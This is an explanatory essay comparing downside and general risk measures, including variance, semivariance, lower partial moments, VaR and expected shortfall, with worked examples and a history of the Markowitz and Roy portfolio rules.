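# Downside risk measures and general risk measures in decisions under uncertainty

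## What each kind of risk measure counts

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain outcome into a single number, so that people can compare the risk of uncertain options. Investors use risk measures to build portfolios, insurers and banks use them to decide how much capital to hold against losses, and some researchers use them to train software to act under uncertainty. The usual word for an uncertain option is a prospect, meaning a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. That list contains far more information than one number can, so any risk measure discards most of it. Researchers have argued since the 1950s about which part to keep.

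Variance, the most familiar risk measure, rises whenever outcomes spread further from their average, whether the spread comes from windfalls or disasters. Measures that respond to both are called general risk measures, while downside risk measures respond only to results worse than some reference point.

Two gambles show the difference. Gamble A gains 90 with probability 0.1 and loses 10 otherwise, roughly like buying a lottery ticket. Gamble B loses 90 with probability 0.1 and gains 10 otherwise, like selling that ticket. Both have a mean of 0, but whether they are equally risky depends on what the risk measure counts.

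### Risk as a distance from certainty

Many later writers use definitions from actuarial science. Dhaene, Goovaerts and Kaas (2003), in *Economic Capital Allocation Derived from Risk Measures*, as quoted in *Consistent Measures of Risk* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2006), treat risk as a distance between the risky situation and the corresponding situation without risk. An "overall" risk measure counts both favourable and unfavourable discrepancies towards this distance, while a "downside" risk measure counts only the unfavourable ones. Dhaene, Goovaerts and Kaas (2001), in *Risk Measures, Measures for Insolvency Risk and Economical Capital Allocation*, had already made a similar distinction for insurers between measures that reflect both negative and positive results and measures of insolvency risk, which deal with ruin.

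Different papers use different names for the same kind of risk measure. Daníelsson and colleagues call these measures "overall". Goovaerts, Dhaene and Kaas (2002) call them "two-sided" in a working-paper version of *Economic capital allocation derived from risk measures*, and Spooner and Savani (2020) call them "general" in *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints*, a paper on reinforcement learning (the training of software by reward). "General" here means two-sided, but in much of the neighbouring literature it means "broad" or "all-purpose". For example, the "general deviation measures" in *Generalized deviations in risk analysis* (Rockafellar, Uryasev and Zabarankin, 2006) form a wide class whose members need not treat ups and downs alike, so some of them are downside measures.

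The definition also doesn't specify the corresponding riskless situation. It could be receiving the prospect's mean for certain, keeping what one has, or reaching a return promised to a client. For A and B, the mean and the status quo are both 0, which simplifies the arithmetic. For most real prospects they differ, and the ranking under a given measure can change with the reference point.

### Measures that count both directions

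Write X for the outcome, μ for its mean and E[…] for an expected value, the average of a quantity weighted by probability. The variance is the mean squared distance from the mean:

Variance = E[(X − μ)²]

For A this comes to 0.1 × 90² + 0.9 × 10² = 810 + 90 = 900. For B the same two terms appear, with the 810 now coming from the loss. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 30 for each gamble, and people in finance call it volatility. The mean absolute deviation skips the squaring:

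Mean absolute deviation = E[|X − μ|]

The mean absolute deviation is 9 + 9 = 18 for both. These ties occur because B is A with every sign reversed, and any measure that treats distances above and below the mean alike gives a prospect and its mirror image the same score. Nine tenths of A's variance of 900 comes from the chance of winning, so the figure mostly reflects the size of the prize rather than the danger in A.

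Daníelsson and colleagues also put the interquartile range and beta in this group. The interquartile range is the gap between the outcome a quarter of the way up the distribution and the outcome three quarters of the way up. It is useful when the distribution's tails are so heavy that the variance does not exist, but it can miss much of the risk. A and B each have a single outcome with 90% probability, so the interquartile range is 0 for both, even though both are risky. Beta is the prospect's correlation with the whole market multiplied by the ratio of its standard deviation to the market's. Nobody can compute it for A or B alone, because it also depends on the market's outcomes.

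### Shortfalls below a target

The semivariance keeps the squaring and drops the gains. It averages the squared shortfall below the mean, entering zero for every outcome above it:

Semivariance = E[(max(μ − X, 0))²]

For A, the ticket buyer, the only shortfall is 10, with probability 0.9, so the semivariance is 0.9 × 10² = 90. For B, the ticket seller, the only shortfall is 90, with probability 0.1, so the semivariance is 0.1 × 90² = 810. The square roots, or semideviations, are about 9.5 and 28.5. By this measure the seller carries far more risk than the buyer.

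Lower partial moments generalise the idea by letting the user choose both a target t and an exponent k:

Lower partial moment of order k = E[(max(t − X, 0))ᵏ]

Setting t at the mean and k at 2 gives back the semivariance. With k = 1 the formula yields the average shortfall. With k = 0, read as counting 1 for each outcome below the target and 0 for the rest, it reduces to the probability of falling short. The exponent expresses how much worse a large shortfall is than a small one, and its effect on the two gambles is drastic. With the target at 0:

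- at order 0, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.1, so A is the riskier gamble;
- at order 1, both score 9;
- at order 2, A scores 90 and B scores 810, so B is the riskier gamble.

In general B's score is 9ᵏ⁻¹ times A's. All three are downside measures in good standing, and between them they deliver every possible verdict.

Daníelsson and colleagues give a formula that makes the tie at order 1 easy to see. The average shortfall below a target equals the area under the distribution function (the curve giving the probability of an outcome at or below each level) from the far left up to the target. For A that area is a rectangle 10 wide and 0.9 high, and for B it is 90 wide and 0.1 high, so both areas are 9. Order 2 gives extra weight to the parts of the area far from the target, so B has the larger risk measure. Order 0 depends only on the height of the curve at the target.

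Losses can be risky because they are frequent or because they are large, and downside measures differ in how they weigh the two. *Risk Quantization by Magnitude and Propensity* (2021) argues that risk intrinsically involves both, and compares a loss of 1,000 at probability 0.1 with a loss of 200 at probability 0.5. The expected loss is 100 in each case, so the pair has the same structure as B and A. Excluding gains from a measure does not determine how it should weigh frequency against size.

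The tie at order 1 has another source. Deviations above and below the mean always balance, so the average shortfall below the mean is exactly half the mean absolute deviation for any prospect. This shortfall is a downside measure by definition, because it counts only outcomes below the mean, but it always ranks prospects in the same order as the mean absolute deviation.

That changes when the target is no longer the mean. With a target of −20, A never falls short and B has an average shortfall of 7. With a target of 20, both gambles can ordinarily fall short, and the average shortfall is 27 for A and 20 for B. So an investor who needs 20 and cares about the average shortfall should prefer B, while one who can absorb a loss of 20 and no more should prefer A. Enlarging the prizes also raises a target set at the mean but not a fixed target, so even a semivariance measured from the mean depends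 indirectly on the gains.

### The worst cases

Value at risk and expected shortfall start from a probability instead of a target. Both are stated as losses, so a gain appears as a negative number. Value at risk (VaR), which the bank J. P. Morgan proposed in the early 1990s, is the smallest loss level that the actual loss exceeds with probability no more than p:

VaR = the smallest ℓ for which P(loss > ℓ) ≤ p

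A "95% VaR" sets p at 5%. Expected shortfall (ES), also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst fraction p of cases. Equivalently, it is the average of the VaRs at all probabilities from 0 up to p:

ES = (1/p) × the integral of VaR over probabilities from 0 to p

At 95%, VaR and ES are both 10 for A and both 90 for B. At that level they agree with the semivariance about which gamble is worse. The agreement depends on the level, though:

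| Worst fraction p | VaR of A | VaR of B | ES of A | ES of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 10% | 10 | −10 | 10 | 90 |
| 20% | 10 | −10 | 10 | 40 |
| 50% | 10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |

At p = 10%, B's large loss is just rare enough that VaR excludes it, so B's VaR drops from a loss of 90 to a gain of 10 even though the gamble has not changed. ES averages over the whole tail, so it declines gradually as the worst fraction grows to include good outcomes. In the worst fifth of cases, B loses 90 half the time and gains 10 the other half, an average loss of 40, so ES at that level already counts gains. Calling ES a downside measure is reasonable for the small fractions that people use in practice but misleading for large ones, since at p = 100% it equals the mean with its sign reversed.

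ES is closely related to the lower partial moments. The textbook section *Alternative Risk Measures* shows that the average shortfall, with the target set at the VaR outcome, measures how far the tail extends beyond VaR. Dividing that shortfall by p and adding VaR gives ES. For B at p = 20%, the VaR outcome is a gain of 10, so VaR is −10. The average shortfall below that outcome is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so ES is −10 + 10/0.2 = 40, as in the table. A user of lower partial moments has to choose a target in advance, whereas a user of ES chooses a probability, which determines the target from the prospect's distribution.

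Many practitioners use "expected shortfall" for a slightly different quantity, the tail conditional expectation, which is the average loss given that the loss is at least as large as VaR. The two are equal when outcomes vary continuously, but they can differ greatly when a single outcome has a sizeable probability, as with a bond that either defaults or pays. For B at p = 20%, VaR is −10 and every outcome is at least that bad, so the tail conditional expectation averages over the whole gamble and equals 0, while expected shortfall is 40. A, at 10, therefore looks riskier than B on the tail conditional expectation but less risky on expected shortfall. Daníelsson and colleagues reserve the name "expected shortfall" for the version that averages over exactly the fraction p, partly because the tail conditional expectation can conflict with stochastic dominance, a test of whether one prospect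 is better than another for a whole class of decision makers.

### One formula for both kinds

So far the general and the downside measures look like separate inventions. In fact most of them are settings of one formula, which Stone (1973), in *A General Class of Three-Parameter Risk Measures*, put forward and which Pedersen and Satchell (1998), in *An Extended Family of Financial-Risk Measures*, later restated and enlarged. For each outcome, take its distance from a reference point and raise it to a power k. Average the results over the outcomes up to some cut-off, entering zero for the rest, and then take the k-th root:

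Risk = (E[|X − reference|ᵏ, counting only X ≤ cut-off])^(1/k)

A reference point, a cut-off and an exponent together define a risk measure. The measure is general if it has no cut-off and a downside measure if the cut-off is at or below the reference point.

| Measure | Reference point | Outcomes counted | Exponent | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | mean | all | 2 | 30 | 30 |
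| Mean absolute deviation | mean | all | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Semideviation | mean | below the mean | 2 | 9.5 | 28.5 |
| Average shortfall, target 0 | 0 | below 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Average shortfall, target 20 | 20 | below 20 | 1 | 27 | 20 |
| Probability of loss (no root) | 0 | below 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The reference point and the cut-off are usually the same in downside measures, but they are separate choices. To isolate catastrophes, one could measure distance from the mean but count only outcomes below −50. A would then score 0 and B would still score 28.5. The distinction also explains a discrepancy in Pedersen and Satchell, who first write the semideviation with the cut-off at 0 and later with the cut-off at the mean, which is the standard version. Both versions give the same result for A and B. But for a prospect with a mean of 100 and no outcome below 0, the version with the cut-off at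 0 gives a risk of 0.

Pedersen and Satchell extend the family in two ways. They let the outer power vary freely, so the family includes the variance and semivariance as well as their roots, and they multiply each outcome's contribution by a weight that depends on its rank in the distribution. The weight allows the family to include measures such as the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It also allows the family to include ES for continuous outcomes. If the worst fraction p has weight 1/p, everything else has weight 0, and distance is measured from 0 with exponent 1, the formula gives the average loss in the tail, provided that everything in the tail is a loss.

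Some measures outside even the extended family show that the border between general and downside measures is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Pedersen and Satchell describe a 1993 measure by Kijima and Ohnishi that counts deviations on both sides of the mean but weights them differently. Suppose a user squares the deviations and weights the unfavourable ones three times as heavily. Before taking the square root, A scores 810 + 3 × 90 = 1,080 and B scores 90 + 3 × 810 = 2,520. Gains still add to the risk, but the mirror-image gambles no longer tie. By the definition from Dhaene and his co-authors, this is a general measure because both directions contribute. Spooner and Savani, however, require a general measure to account for both directions equally, so on their wording it is neither general nor downside. The definition from Dhaene and his co-authors is older and more useful, because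 it can classify every such weighting. Still, as the weight on gains shrinks towards zero, the measure gradually approaches a semideviation, yet that definition classifies it as general until the weight reaches zero.

Omega, a ratio that Daníelsson and colleagues list among the downside measures, is harder to classify. It divides the average shortfall below a target by the average excess above it. At a target of 0, it equals 9/9 = 1 for both gambles. Favourable outcomes lower Omega, and neither half of the definition covers a measure that behaves this way.

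### Spread or required capital

The measures also differ in how they respond to a guaranteed payment. A and B do not show this difference as they stand, because both have a mean of zero. If 100 is added to each gamble, A pays 190 or 90, and B pays 10 or 110. The variance is still 900 for both, and the semivariances are still 90 and 810, because the mean rises by the same amount as the outcomes. The probability of loss falls to zero for both. The 95% VaR and ES become −90 for A and −10 for B. They are negative because no loss is possible, and their size is the amount the holder could give up without risking a loss.

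*Risk measures* (Albrecht, 2003) describes two conceptions of risk. The first is the size of deviations from a target, in one direction or both, and the second is the capital or premium that the prospect makes necessary. Variance and semivariance fit naturally with the first, and VaR and ES with the second. This division differs from the one between general and downside measures, since variance is a general measure and semivariance a downside measure, but both measure deviations. Comparisons of variance with ES often change both the conception of risk and whether the measure is general or downside.

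Researchers disagree about whether a risk measure should reflect the mean. Pedersen and Satchell require that adding a constant never increase measured risk, which in effect means that it should not change it. They accept that a coin toss for plus or minus 1 is then exactly as risky as the same toss with a very large sum added to both outcomes. They argue that risk should mean only dispersion and that the mean should enter the decision separately. Goovaerts and colleagues argue that a risk measure should include something that reflects the mean, and they give an insurer's example. A claim that will fall somewhere between 9 and 10 has some spread and a claim of exactly 20 has none, but the second is certain to cost more.

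Both positions make sense for their intended uses. An investor who weighs risk against the mean return would count the mean twice by using ES for the risk, while an insurer who needs a single figure for capital must include the mean. Subtracting the expected loss from ES converts one kind of measure into the other, and *Risk Budgeting Portfolios* (2022) lists the result among its asymmetric deviation measures. With the extra 100, this gives −90 − (−100) = 10 for A and −10 − (−100) = 90 for B, the same figures as without the payment.

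## The case for counting deviations in both directions

Defenders of variance argue that a measure which includes gains can still lead to good choices, though few of them believe that investors dislike gains. They also argue that such a measure is easier to compute, combine across assets and estimate from data than one which leaves gains out. Harry Markowitz, the economist who built modern portfolio theory on variance, still defended it on such grounds sixty years later, though he agreed that a downside measure describes risk more naturally.

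### Why Markowitz chose variance

As a doctoral student in Chicago, Markowitz read a book that valued a stock by the present value of its future dividends. He recalls in *Biographical*, a note for the Nobel Foundation, realizing that an investor who cares only about expected value should put everything into the single most promising security. But sensible investors diversify, because they also care about risk. Variance "came to mind" as a measure of risk, and the idea seemed more plausible because a portfolio's variance depends on how its securities move together.

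Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, turned the idea into a rule. The investor judges each portfolio by its expected return and variance, and chooses from the efficient ones. A portfolio is efficient if no other offers at least as much expected return for less variance, or more expected return for no more variance. The paper introduces variance only as a commonly used measure of dispersion. Markowitz (1991) quotes the modest original conjecture that the rule is reasonable as "a working hypothesis and a working maxim" for institutions that want yield and avoid risk and gambling.

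A 1959 book, also called *Portfolio Selection*, gave a chapter to semivariance. *Avoiding the Downside* (Markowitz, Starer and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the passage that compares semivariance with variance. The 1959 book favoured semivariance for the quality of the resulting portfolios, because minimising variance means avoiding extreme gains as well as extreme losses. It favoured variance for "cost, convenience, and familiarity" (quoted in *Volatility*, Estrada, 2026), although it described familiarity as transient.

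Markowitz went further in his Nobel lecture, published as *Foundations of Portfolio Theory* (1991), where he said that semivariance "seems more plausible than variance as a measure of risk". Two years later, he and his co-authors wrote that semideviation suits investors better because they worry about underperformance, not overperformance. He did not withdraw the practical case for variance in either work.

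### Combining assets

The covariance of two assets is the expected product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise and fall together. For a portfolio with a share w in asset A and the rest in asset B:

Variance = w² × Var(A) + (1 − w)² × Var(B) + 2w(1 − w) × Cov(A, B)

Suppose gambles A and B from the previous section are the two sides of one lottery ticket, so that A gains 90 exactly when B loses 90. Both variances are 900, and the covariance is 0.1 × 90 × (−90) + 0.9 × (−10) × 10 = −900. The formula gives a portfolio variance of 900 × (2w − 1)², which is zero for an even split because the two positions cancel. An investor can compute the two variances and the covariance once and use them for every mix.

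Semivariance has a matching formula that uses semicovariances. A semicovariance averages the same products only over the cases in which the whole portfolio falls below its target, which is 0 here. Those cases depend on the mix, because a portfolio loses money when the ticket loses if more than half of it is in A, and when the ticket wins if less than half is.

| Share in A | Portfolio loses if the ticket | Term for A | Term for B | Semicovariance | Portfolio semivariance |
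|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | loses | 90 | 90 | −90 | 22.5 |
| 25% | wins | 810 | 810 | −810 | 202.5 |

So the investor can't work out the inputs without already knowing the weights they are meant to determine. The same problem arises with real assets. Markowitz and colleagues use the 1959 book's data on three securities from 1937 to 1954. All three fell in 1937, so that year counts towards the semivariance of any portfolio with no short positions. In 1947 the first security lost 7.1% and the second gained 16.9%, so for a portfolio of those two, that year counts only if the first makes up more than about 70%.

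Estrada's 2008 shortcut computes each semicovariance from the periods in which the individual assets fall short, whatever the portfolio does. This gives a fixed set of inputs but ignores gains on one asset that offset losses on another. For the lottery ticket, it gives semivariances of 90 for A and 810 for B, and a semicovariance of 0 because A and B never lose together. The semivariance of an even split is then 225, although that portfolio cannot lose anything. The error is usually much smaller for stocks, which tend to move together. *Mean-Variance Optimization Is a Good Choice, But for Other Reasons* (2020) compared the shortcut with an exact search on simulated returns for pairs of stocks. The shortcut raised the portfolio's downside deviation by 2.2% to 8.2% for pairs with correlations close to zero, and by less than 1% for pairs with correlations of 0.3 and 0.743.

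Covariances also explain how far diversification can go. With equal holdings in n assets, the portfolio formula becomes:

Variance = average variance / n + (1 − 1/n) × average covariance

The first term shrinks as the investor adds assets, and the second approaches the average covariance. If every asset has a standard deviation of 30% and every pair a correlation of 0.3, the portfolio's standard deviation is about 18.2% with ten holdings and 16.6% with a hundred, and it never falls below 16.4%. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, calls this the law of the average covariance. Semivariance has no equally simple law, because the relevant averages change with the portfolio.

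### Approximating expected utility

Economists usually judge choices under uncertainty by expected utility. They assign each outcome a number, its utility, and prefer the option with the highest average utility. For someone averse to risk, utility rises more and more slowly as wealth grows, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. Even so, such a person does not need a downside measure for small risks.

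Write R for the return, μ for its mean and U for the utility function. Near the mean, a smooth curve is close to a parabola:

U(R) ≈ U(μ) + U′(μ)(R − μ) + ½U″(μ)(R − μ)²

Now average both sides over all the outcomes. Deviations from the mean average to zero, so the middle term vanishes:

E[U(R)] ≈ U(μ) + ½U″(μ) × variance

A risk-averse person's utility curve has negative curvature (U″ < 0), so variance lowers expected utility. Gains count toward the variance because the curve bends away from a straight line on both sides of the mean. The mean includes gains at full value, and the variance term adjusts for the fact that the last part of a large gain adds less utility than the first part.

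The two gambles can test the approximation. Here, the true cost of a gamble is the certain loss that a person with logarithmic utility of wealth would find exactly as bad. The table compares this cost with the formula's results using the variance and using twice the semivariance instead.

| Wealth | Gamble | True cost | Using variance | Using twice the semivariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
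| 1,000 | B | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 100 | A | 3.0 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| 100 | B | 13.5 | 4.4 | 7.8 |

With wealth of 1,000, variance is nearly right, and semivariance greatly exaggerates the difference between the gambles. I think this is the best theoretical argument for variance, because it doesn't assume that anyone dislikes gains or that returns are symmetric. But the argument requires a smooth utility curve and modest stakes. With wealth of 100, B can take away nine tenths of what the person owns, and variance misses most of that danger.

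The next term of the expansion, one sixth of U‴(μ) times the average cubed deviation, shows what goes wrong. The average cubed deviation is positive when the large deviations are mostly gains and negative when they are mostly losses. It is +72,000 for A and −72,000 for B. Logarithmic utility has a positive U‴, so the term favours A. Cubed deviations matter much less than squared ones when stakes are small relative to wealth, but they can decide the ranking when stakes are large.

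Levy and Markowitz tested in 1979 whether actual returns are compact enough for the approximation to work, and Markowitz (2012) summarises the test in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*. They treated each historical series of returns as a probability distribution, computed its average utility both exactly and by a formula using only mean and variance, and correlated the two results across the series. For annual returns on 149 investment companies, the correlation was 0.997 with logarithmic utility and 0.999 with square-root utility. The approximation did badly only for exponential utility, −exp(−b(1 + R)), at high levels of risk aversion, where the correlation fell to 0.949 at b = 3, 0.855 at b = 5 and 0.447 at b = 10.

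Levy and Markowitz did not think the last case mattered much, because an investor with b = 10 would prefer a certain 10% return to an even chance of no return or a gain of a billion per cent. They called such preferences pathologically risk averse. The results for individual stocks are a more serious limitation. For annual returns on 97 stocks, the logarithmic correlation was only 0.880. It rose to 0.995 for monthly returns, which vary less, and to 0.998 for annual returns on random portfolios of five or six stocks.

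These tests compared a limited number of ready-made distributions. *Mean-Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1984) extended the comparison to the infinitely many portfolios an investor can form from a set of securities. Markowitz counts it among several later studies that generally support the approximation. One of them found that the approximation works well even for portfolios of ten call options, whose payoffs are far from symmetric. But another, by Grauer in 1986, found that it can do badly for portfolios with a lot of borrowing, which is consistent with the result for gamble B at low wealth.

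Markowitz challenged supporters of expected shortfall and similar measures to reject expected utility or show that their measure approximates it better. He knew of no such test for any measure other than variance, but *Mean-Semivariance Behavior* (Estrada, 2003) had already reported one for semivariance. It repeated the Levy–Markowitz test on monthly returns from 50 national stock markets, with twice the semivariance in place of the variance. Averaged over the utility functions, the correlation with expected utility was 0.979 for semivariance and 0.973 for variance. Variance did slightly better with logarithmic utility (0.996 against 0.989), and semivariance did better at b = 10 (0.825 against 0.759).

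So the high correlations are not evidence for variance in particular. They are also easy to obtain, because a market with a higher mean return tends to have higher expected utility whichever risk measure is used in the formula. They do show that a diversified investor with ordinary risk aversion rarely makes a large mistake by using variance.

Karl Borch proved that ranking prospects by mean and variance cannot replace expected utility in general. *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) quotes his conclusion that such a ranking "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice". His proof covers every conceivable prospect, whereas Markowitz's claim was about the returns that investors actually meet. Borch's objection had almost no effect on the practice of finance.

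### When the two kinds agree

If a distribution is symmetric, each outcome above the mean has an equally likely outcome the same distance below it. Variance includes squared deviations on both sides of the mean and semivariance includes only those below it, so the semivariance about the mean is exactly half the variance. The two measures therefore rank symmetric distributions in the same order.

Markowitz and colleagues turn this into a rough test of asymmetry by dividing the variance by twice the semivariance. The ratio is 1 for symmetric distributions, 900/180 = 5 for gamble A, and 900/1,620, or about 0.56, for gamble B.

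The agreement covers more downside measures when asset returns are jointly elliptical, meaning that the contours of equal probability density are ellipses or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Examples are the multivariate normal distribution and the heavier-tailed multivariate Student t distribution. Within one such family, every portfolio's return has the form μ + σZ, where μ is the portfolio's mean return, σ is its standard deviation, and Z is a symmetric random quantity with the same distribution for all portfolios. The semideviation is then σ/√2, and expected shortfall is a constant times σ, minus μ. Among portfolios with the same mean, the one with the smallest σ therefore has the lowest risk by all of these measures.

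A fixed target makes little difference when the means are equal, because the average shortfall and the average squared shortfall never fall as σ rises. But if the target lies above the mean, the probability of missing it falls as σ rises.

When the means differ as well, a fixed target can lead to a different portfolio even if all returns are normal. *Mean-Variance Optimization Is a Good Choice* gives an example with two simulated assets and a target of 0. When both assets have a mean of 0, minimising variance and minimising downside deviation give the same result. With means of 0.02 and 0.01, the portfolio with the lowest variance has a downside deviation of 0.05908, which is about a quarter of one per cent above the lowest achievable figure of 0.05894.

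The case for variance is stronger when returns are close to symmetric. Estrada's 2003 paper reports that monthly stock returns in developed markets do not depart significantly from normality, but that daily and other high-frequency returns do, as do returns in emerging markets. Options, insurance claims and loans that either default or pay are even less symmetric.

### Learning from gains about losses

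The comparisons so far assume a known distribution. In practice, investors estimate it from past returns, and a downside measure discards many of those returns. Of the 120 monthly returns in ten years of data, roughly 60 fall below the mean, and only six make up the worst 5% that determines expected shortfall at that level.

If returns are symmetric, a gain above the mean is as informative about the size of likely losses as a loss is. An investor who cares only about semivariance can therefore estimate it as half the sample variance. For normal returns and a target fixed at the known mean, estimating semivariance directly from the returns below the mean takes 2.5 times as many observations to reach the same precision. If the investor also has to estimate the mean from the same returns, some of the errors cancel and the factor drops to about 1.2, well below the factor of about 2 that discarding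 half the observations would suggest.

The drawback of using half the variance is that, when returns are skewed, it differs from the semivariance however much data the investor has. *Mean-Variance Optimization Is a Good Choice* measured this trade-off with monthly returns on four stocks from 1973 to 2016. The study drew 500,000 returns at random from each stock's history, so that the true semivariance was known, and compared the average squared error of the two estimates for samples of different lengths.

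| Skewness of the stock's returns | When the direct estimate of semivariance is better |
|---|---|
| about 0 | never in the samples tested |
| −0.44 | from about 800 months |
| 0.42 | from about 300 months |
| 2.79 | always |

Eight hundred months is nearly 67 years, longer than most companies' useful records. The direct estimate catches up sooner when skewness is positive, because more observations lie below the mean. This is awkward for downside measures, since investors most want a separate measure of the downside when skewness is negative and there are rare large losses.

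Statisticians also have better tools for estimating covariances than semicovariances. Shrinkage, a common one, pulls a noisy covariance estimate towards a simpler pattern and so reduces the average error. According to the paper, there is no known equivalent for semicovariances. This argument for variance is unusual because it applies even to people who care only about losses, but whether it leads to better portfolios has to be tested on market data.

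### Oracle's good year

The main objection to variance is that it can make an investment look dangerous because it did well. *Downside Risk in Practice* (Estrada, 2006) uses the software company Oracle as an example, and Estrada's *Volatility* repeats it. From 1995 to 2004, Oracle's shares had an annual volatility of 91.7%. Most of that volatility came from 1999, when the shares returned 289.8%.

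The same year also added 29 percentage points to Oracle's ten-year average return, so it counted for Oracle in mean–variance analysis as well as against it. But the penalty in this case is much too large. For logarithmic utility, the quadratic approximation around a return of zero is R − ½R², which peaks at a gain of 100% and then declines. At 289.8% it gives a utility of −1.30, which is the true logarithmic utility of losing 73%. The true utility of a 289.8% gain, which nearly quadruples an investor's money, is +1.36.

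A better answer is that Markowitz intended the rule for whole portfolios. A fund with 1% of its money in Oracle at the start of 1999 would have gained 2.9 percentage points from it, well within the range where the parabola is accurate. The low correlation reported earlier for single stocks held for a year also suggests that the rule is less reliable for single stocks.

One could also say that a share which can quadruple in a year can probably fall a long way too, so that the gain was a warning. That is reasonable if the share's proportional moves are roughly symmetric, in which case the counterpart of a 289.8% gain is a loss of about 74%. It fails for something like a lottery ticket, whose buyer can never lose more than the price however large the prize. For a single asset with a few very large gains, then, the objection stands. (In some problems outside investing, too much really is as bad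 as too little, and counting both directions needs no such defence.)

### What faster computers change

Computing has removed most of the cost argument. An investor with a history of returns can minimise semivariance by adding one variable for each period, the shortfall, and requiring it to be at least zero and at least the target minus the portfolio's return:

Minimise the average of zₜ², with zₜ ≥ 0 and zₜ ≥ target − portfolio return in period t

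This is a quadratic programme, like minimising variance, and standard software can solve it. Markowitz and colleagues point out that the 1959 book contained a method for computing these portfolios, and that papers from 1992 and 1993 recast the problem for ordinary mean–variance software. *Mean-Variance Optimization Is a Good Choice* calls the exact solution infeasible with more than a few assets, but that is true of the method it used, a search through a grid of possible portfolios, and not of the quadratic programme.

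Covariances still have the practical advantage of letting an investor work from a compact summary (5,050 variances and covariances for 100 assets), while semivariance needs the full return history or a model of the joint distribution. Covariances also help explain the limits of diversification.

The expected-utility argument for variance is also weaker now, because an investor who can write down a utility function can maximise its average directly over thousands of simulated returns. Many investors cannot write one down, but as Markowitz argued, they can still choose a point on the efficient frontier. They can do the same on a frontier based on semivariance, so this no longer favours variance in particular. The small-risk result still favours variance, and it never depended on how much computation was needed.

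The equivalence for symmetric returns still holds, but it matters less than it did in 1959. It let investors use the measure that required less computation without losing anything, and the difference in computation is now negligible for most portfolios.

The argument from estimation noise is still the strongest, although it is missing from the 1959 list of reasons. Faster computers do not add data to a company's history, so a measure that counts only deviations below the mean still uses only about 60 of a stock's 120 monthly returns.

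## The case for counting only shortfalls

Supporters of downside measures can appeal to the ordinary meaning of "risk", since few people would say that they run a risk of winning. Markowitz accepted this point when he called semivariance more plausible than variance. But ordinary usage doesn't settle how to weigh a small shortfall against a large one, or whether a careful decision maker can safely ignore gains.

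### Roy's safety-first rule

In 1952, the year Markowitz published *Portfolio Selection*, the British economist A. D. Roy proposed a different rule in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets*. Roy's investor names a disaster level and chooses the portfolio least likely to fall below it. Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, state the rule with two conditions: the investor must stay within a budget, and expected final wealth must be at least the disaster level.

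Investors seldom know the whole distribution of returns, so Roy turned to Chebyshev's inequality, an upper limit on the probability that needs only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. For a disaster level d below the mean:

P(X ≤ d) ≤ σ² / (μ − d)²

The limit is smallest when (μ − d)/σ, the number of standard deviations between the mean and disaster, is largest. So this early downside rule relied in practice on a general risk measure, the standard deviation. The limit can also be far above the true probability of disaster. Suppose gamble A gains 90 with probability 0.1 and loses 10 otherwise, while gamble B loses 90 with probability 0.1 and gains 10 otherwise. With disaster at −50, the limit is 900/2,500 = 0.36 for both, but the true probabilities are 0 for A and 0.1 for B.

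An investor who knows the true probabilities would choose A in that case. If the disaster level is −5, the probabilities of disaster become 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the same investor would choose B. This may seem odd for a safety-first investor, because A is the positively skewed gamble, meaning that its rare, extreme outcome is a gain. In *Safety Third*, Pav (2015) finds more generally that whether an investor who follows Roy's rule likes positive skew depends on the investment term, the expected return and the disaster level.

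The rule's main weakness is that the size of a disaster makes no difference. If B lost 900 instead of 90, the probability of disaster would still be 0.1. In terms of expected utility, the rule fits someone whose utility is one constant below the disaster level and a higher constant above it. That is reasonable for a debtor who goes bankrupt whether the shortfall is 1 or 1,000, but not for people whose utility rises steadily with wealth. The economist Paul Samuelson warned in *Risk and Uncertainty* that someone who maximises expected utility cannot in general also maximise the probability of a gain.

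### Fishburn's model

In *Mean-Risk Analysis with Risk Associated with Below-Target Returns* (1977), the decision theorist Peter Fishburn accounts for the size of shortfalls. He measures risk by a lower partial moment, which averages the shortfalls below a target t after raising each to a power α (the k of the first section). In his model, one prospect beats another if it has at least as high a mean and no more risk, and is strictly better on at least one of the two.

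This rule leaves many pairs unranked, because the prospect with the higher mean often has more risk as well. To rank them, the decision maker needs a rate of exchange λ between mean and risk, and the result is a utility function with two pieces:

U(x) = x, if x ≥ t
U(x) = x − λ(t − x)^α, if x < t

The expected value of U is the mean outcome minus λ times the risk. So for someone with this utility function, the mean and Fishburn's risk measure together give expected utility exactly, which meets the challenge Markowitz set for alternatives to variance. How many people have such a utility function is a separate question.

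With the target at 0, A and B are equally risky at α = 1, as before. B is riskier when α is above 1, and A is riskier when α is below 1. Because the means are equal, the less risky gamble is better whatever the value of λ. At α = 2 and λ = 0.01, A is as bad as a certain loss of 0.89, and B is as bad as a certain loss of 7.5.

The exponent α also determines how a person chooses among losses. Suppose the person must choose between a certain loss of 10 and an even chance of losing 20 or nothing. The certain loss has a risk of 10^α, and the gamble has a risk of 0.5 × 20^α, which is 2^(α−1) times as much. When α is above 1, the gamble has the higher risk, so the person is averse to risk below the target. When α is below 1, the second 10 lost adds less risk than the first, so the person gambles in the hope of getting back to the target.

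### Increasing downside risk

Fishburn's model needs a target, but Menezes, Geiss and Tressler (1980) defined downside risk without one in *Increasing Downside Risk*. They describe a change that spreads out a prospect's low outcomes and draws its high outcomes together. The change leaves the mean and the variance the same, yet many people would object to it.

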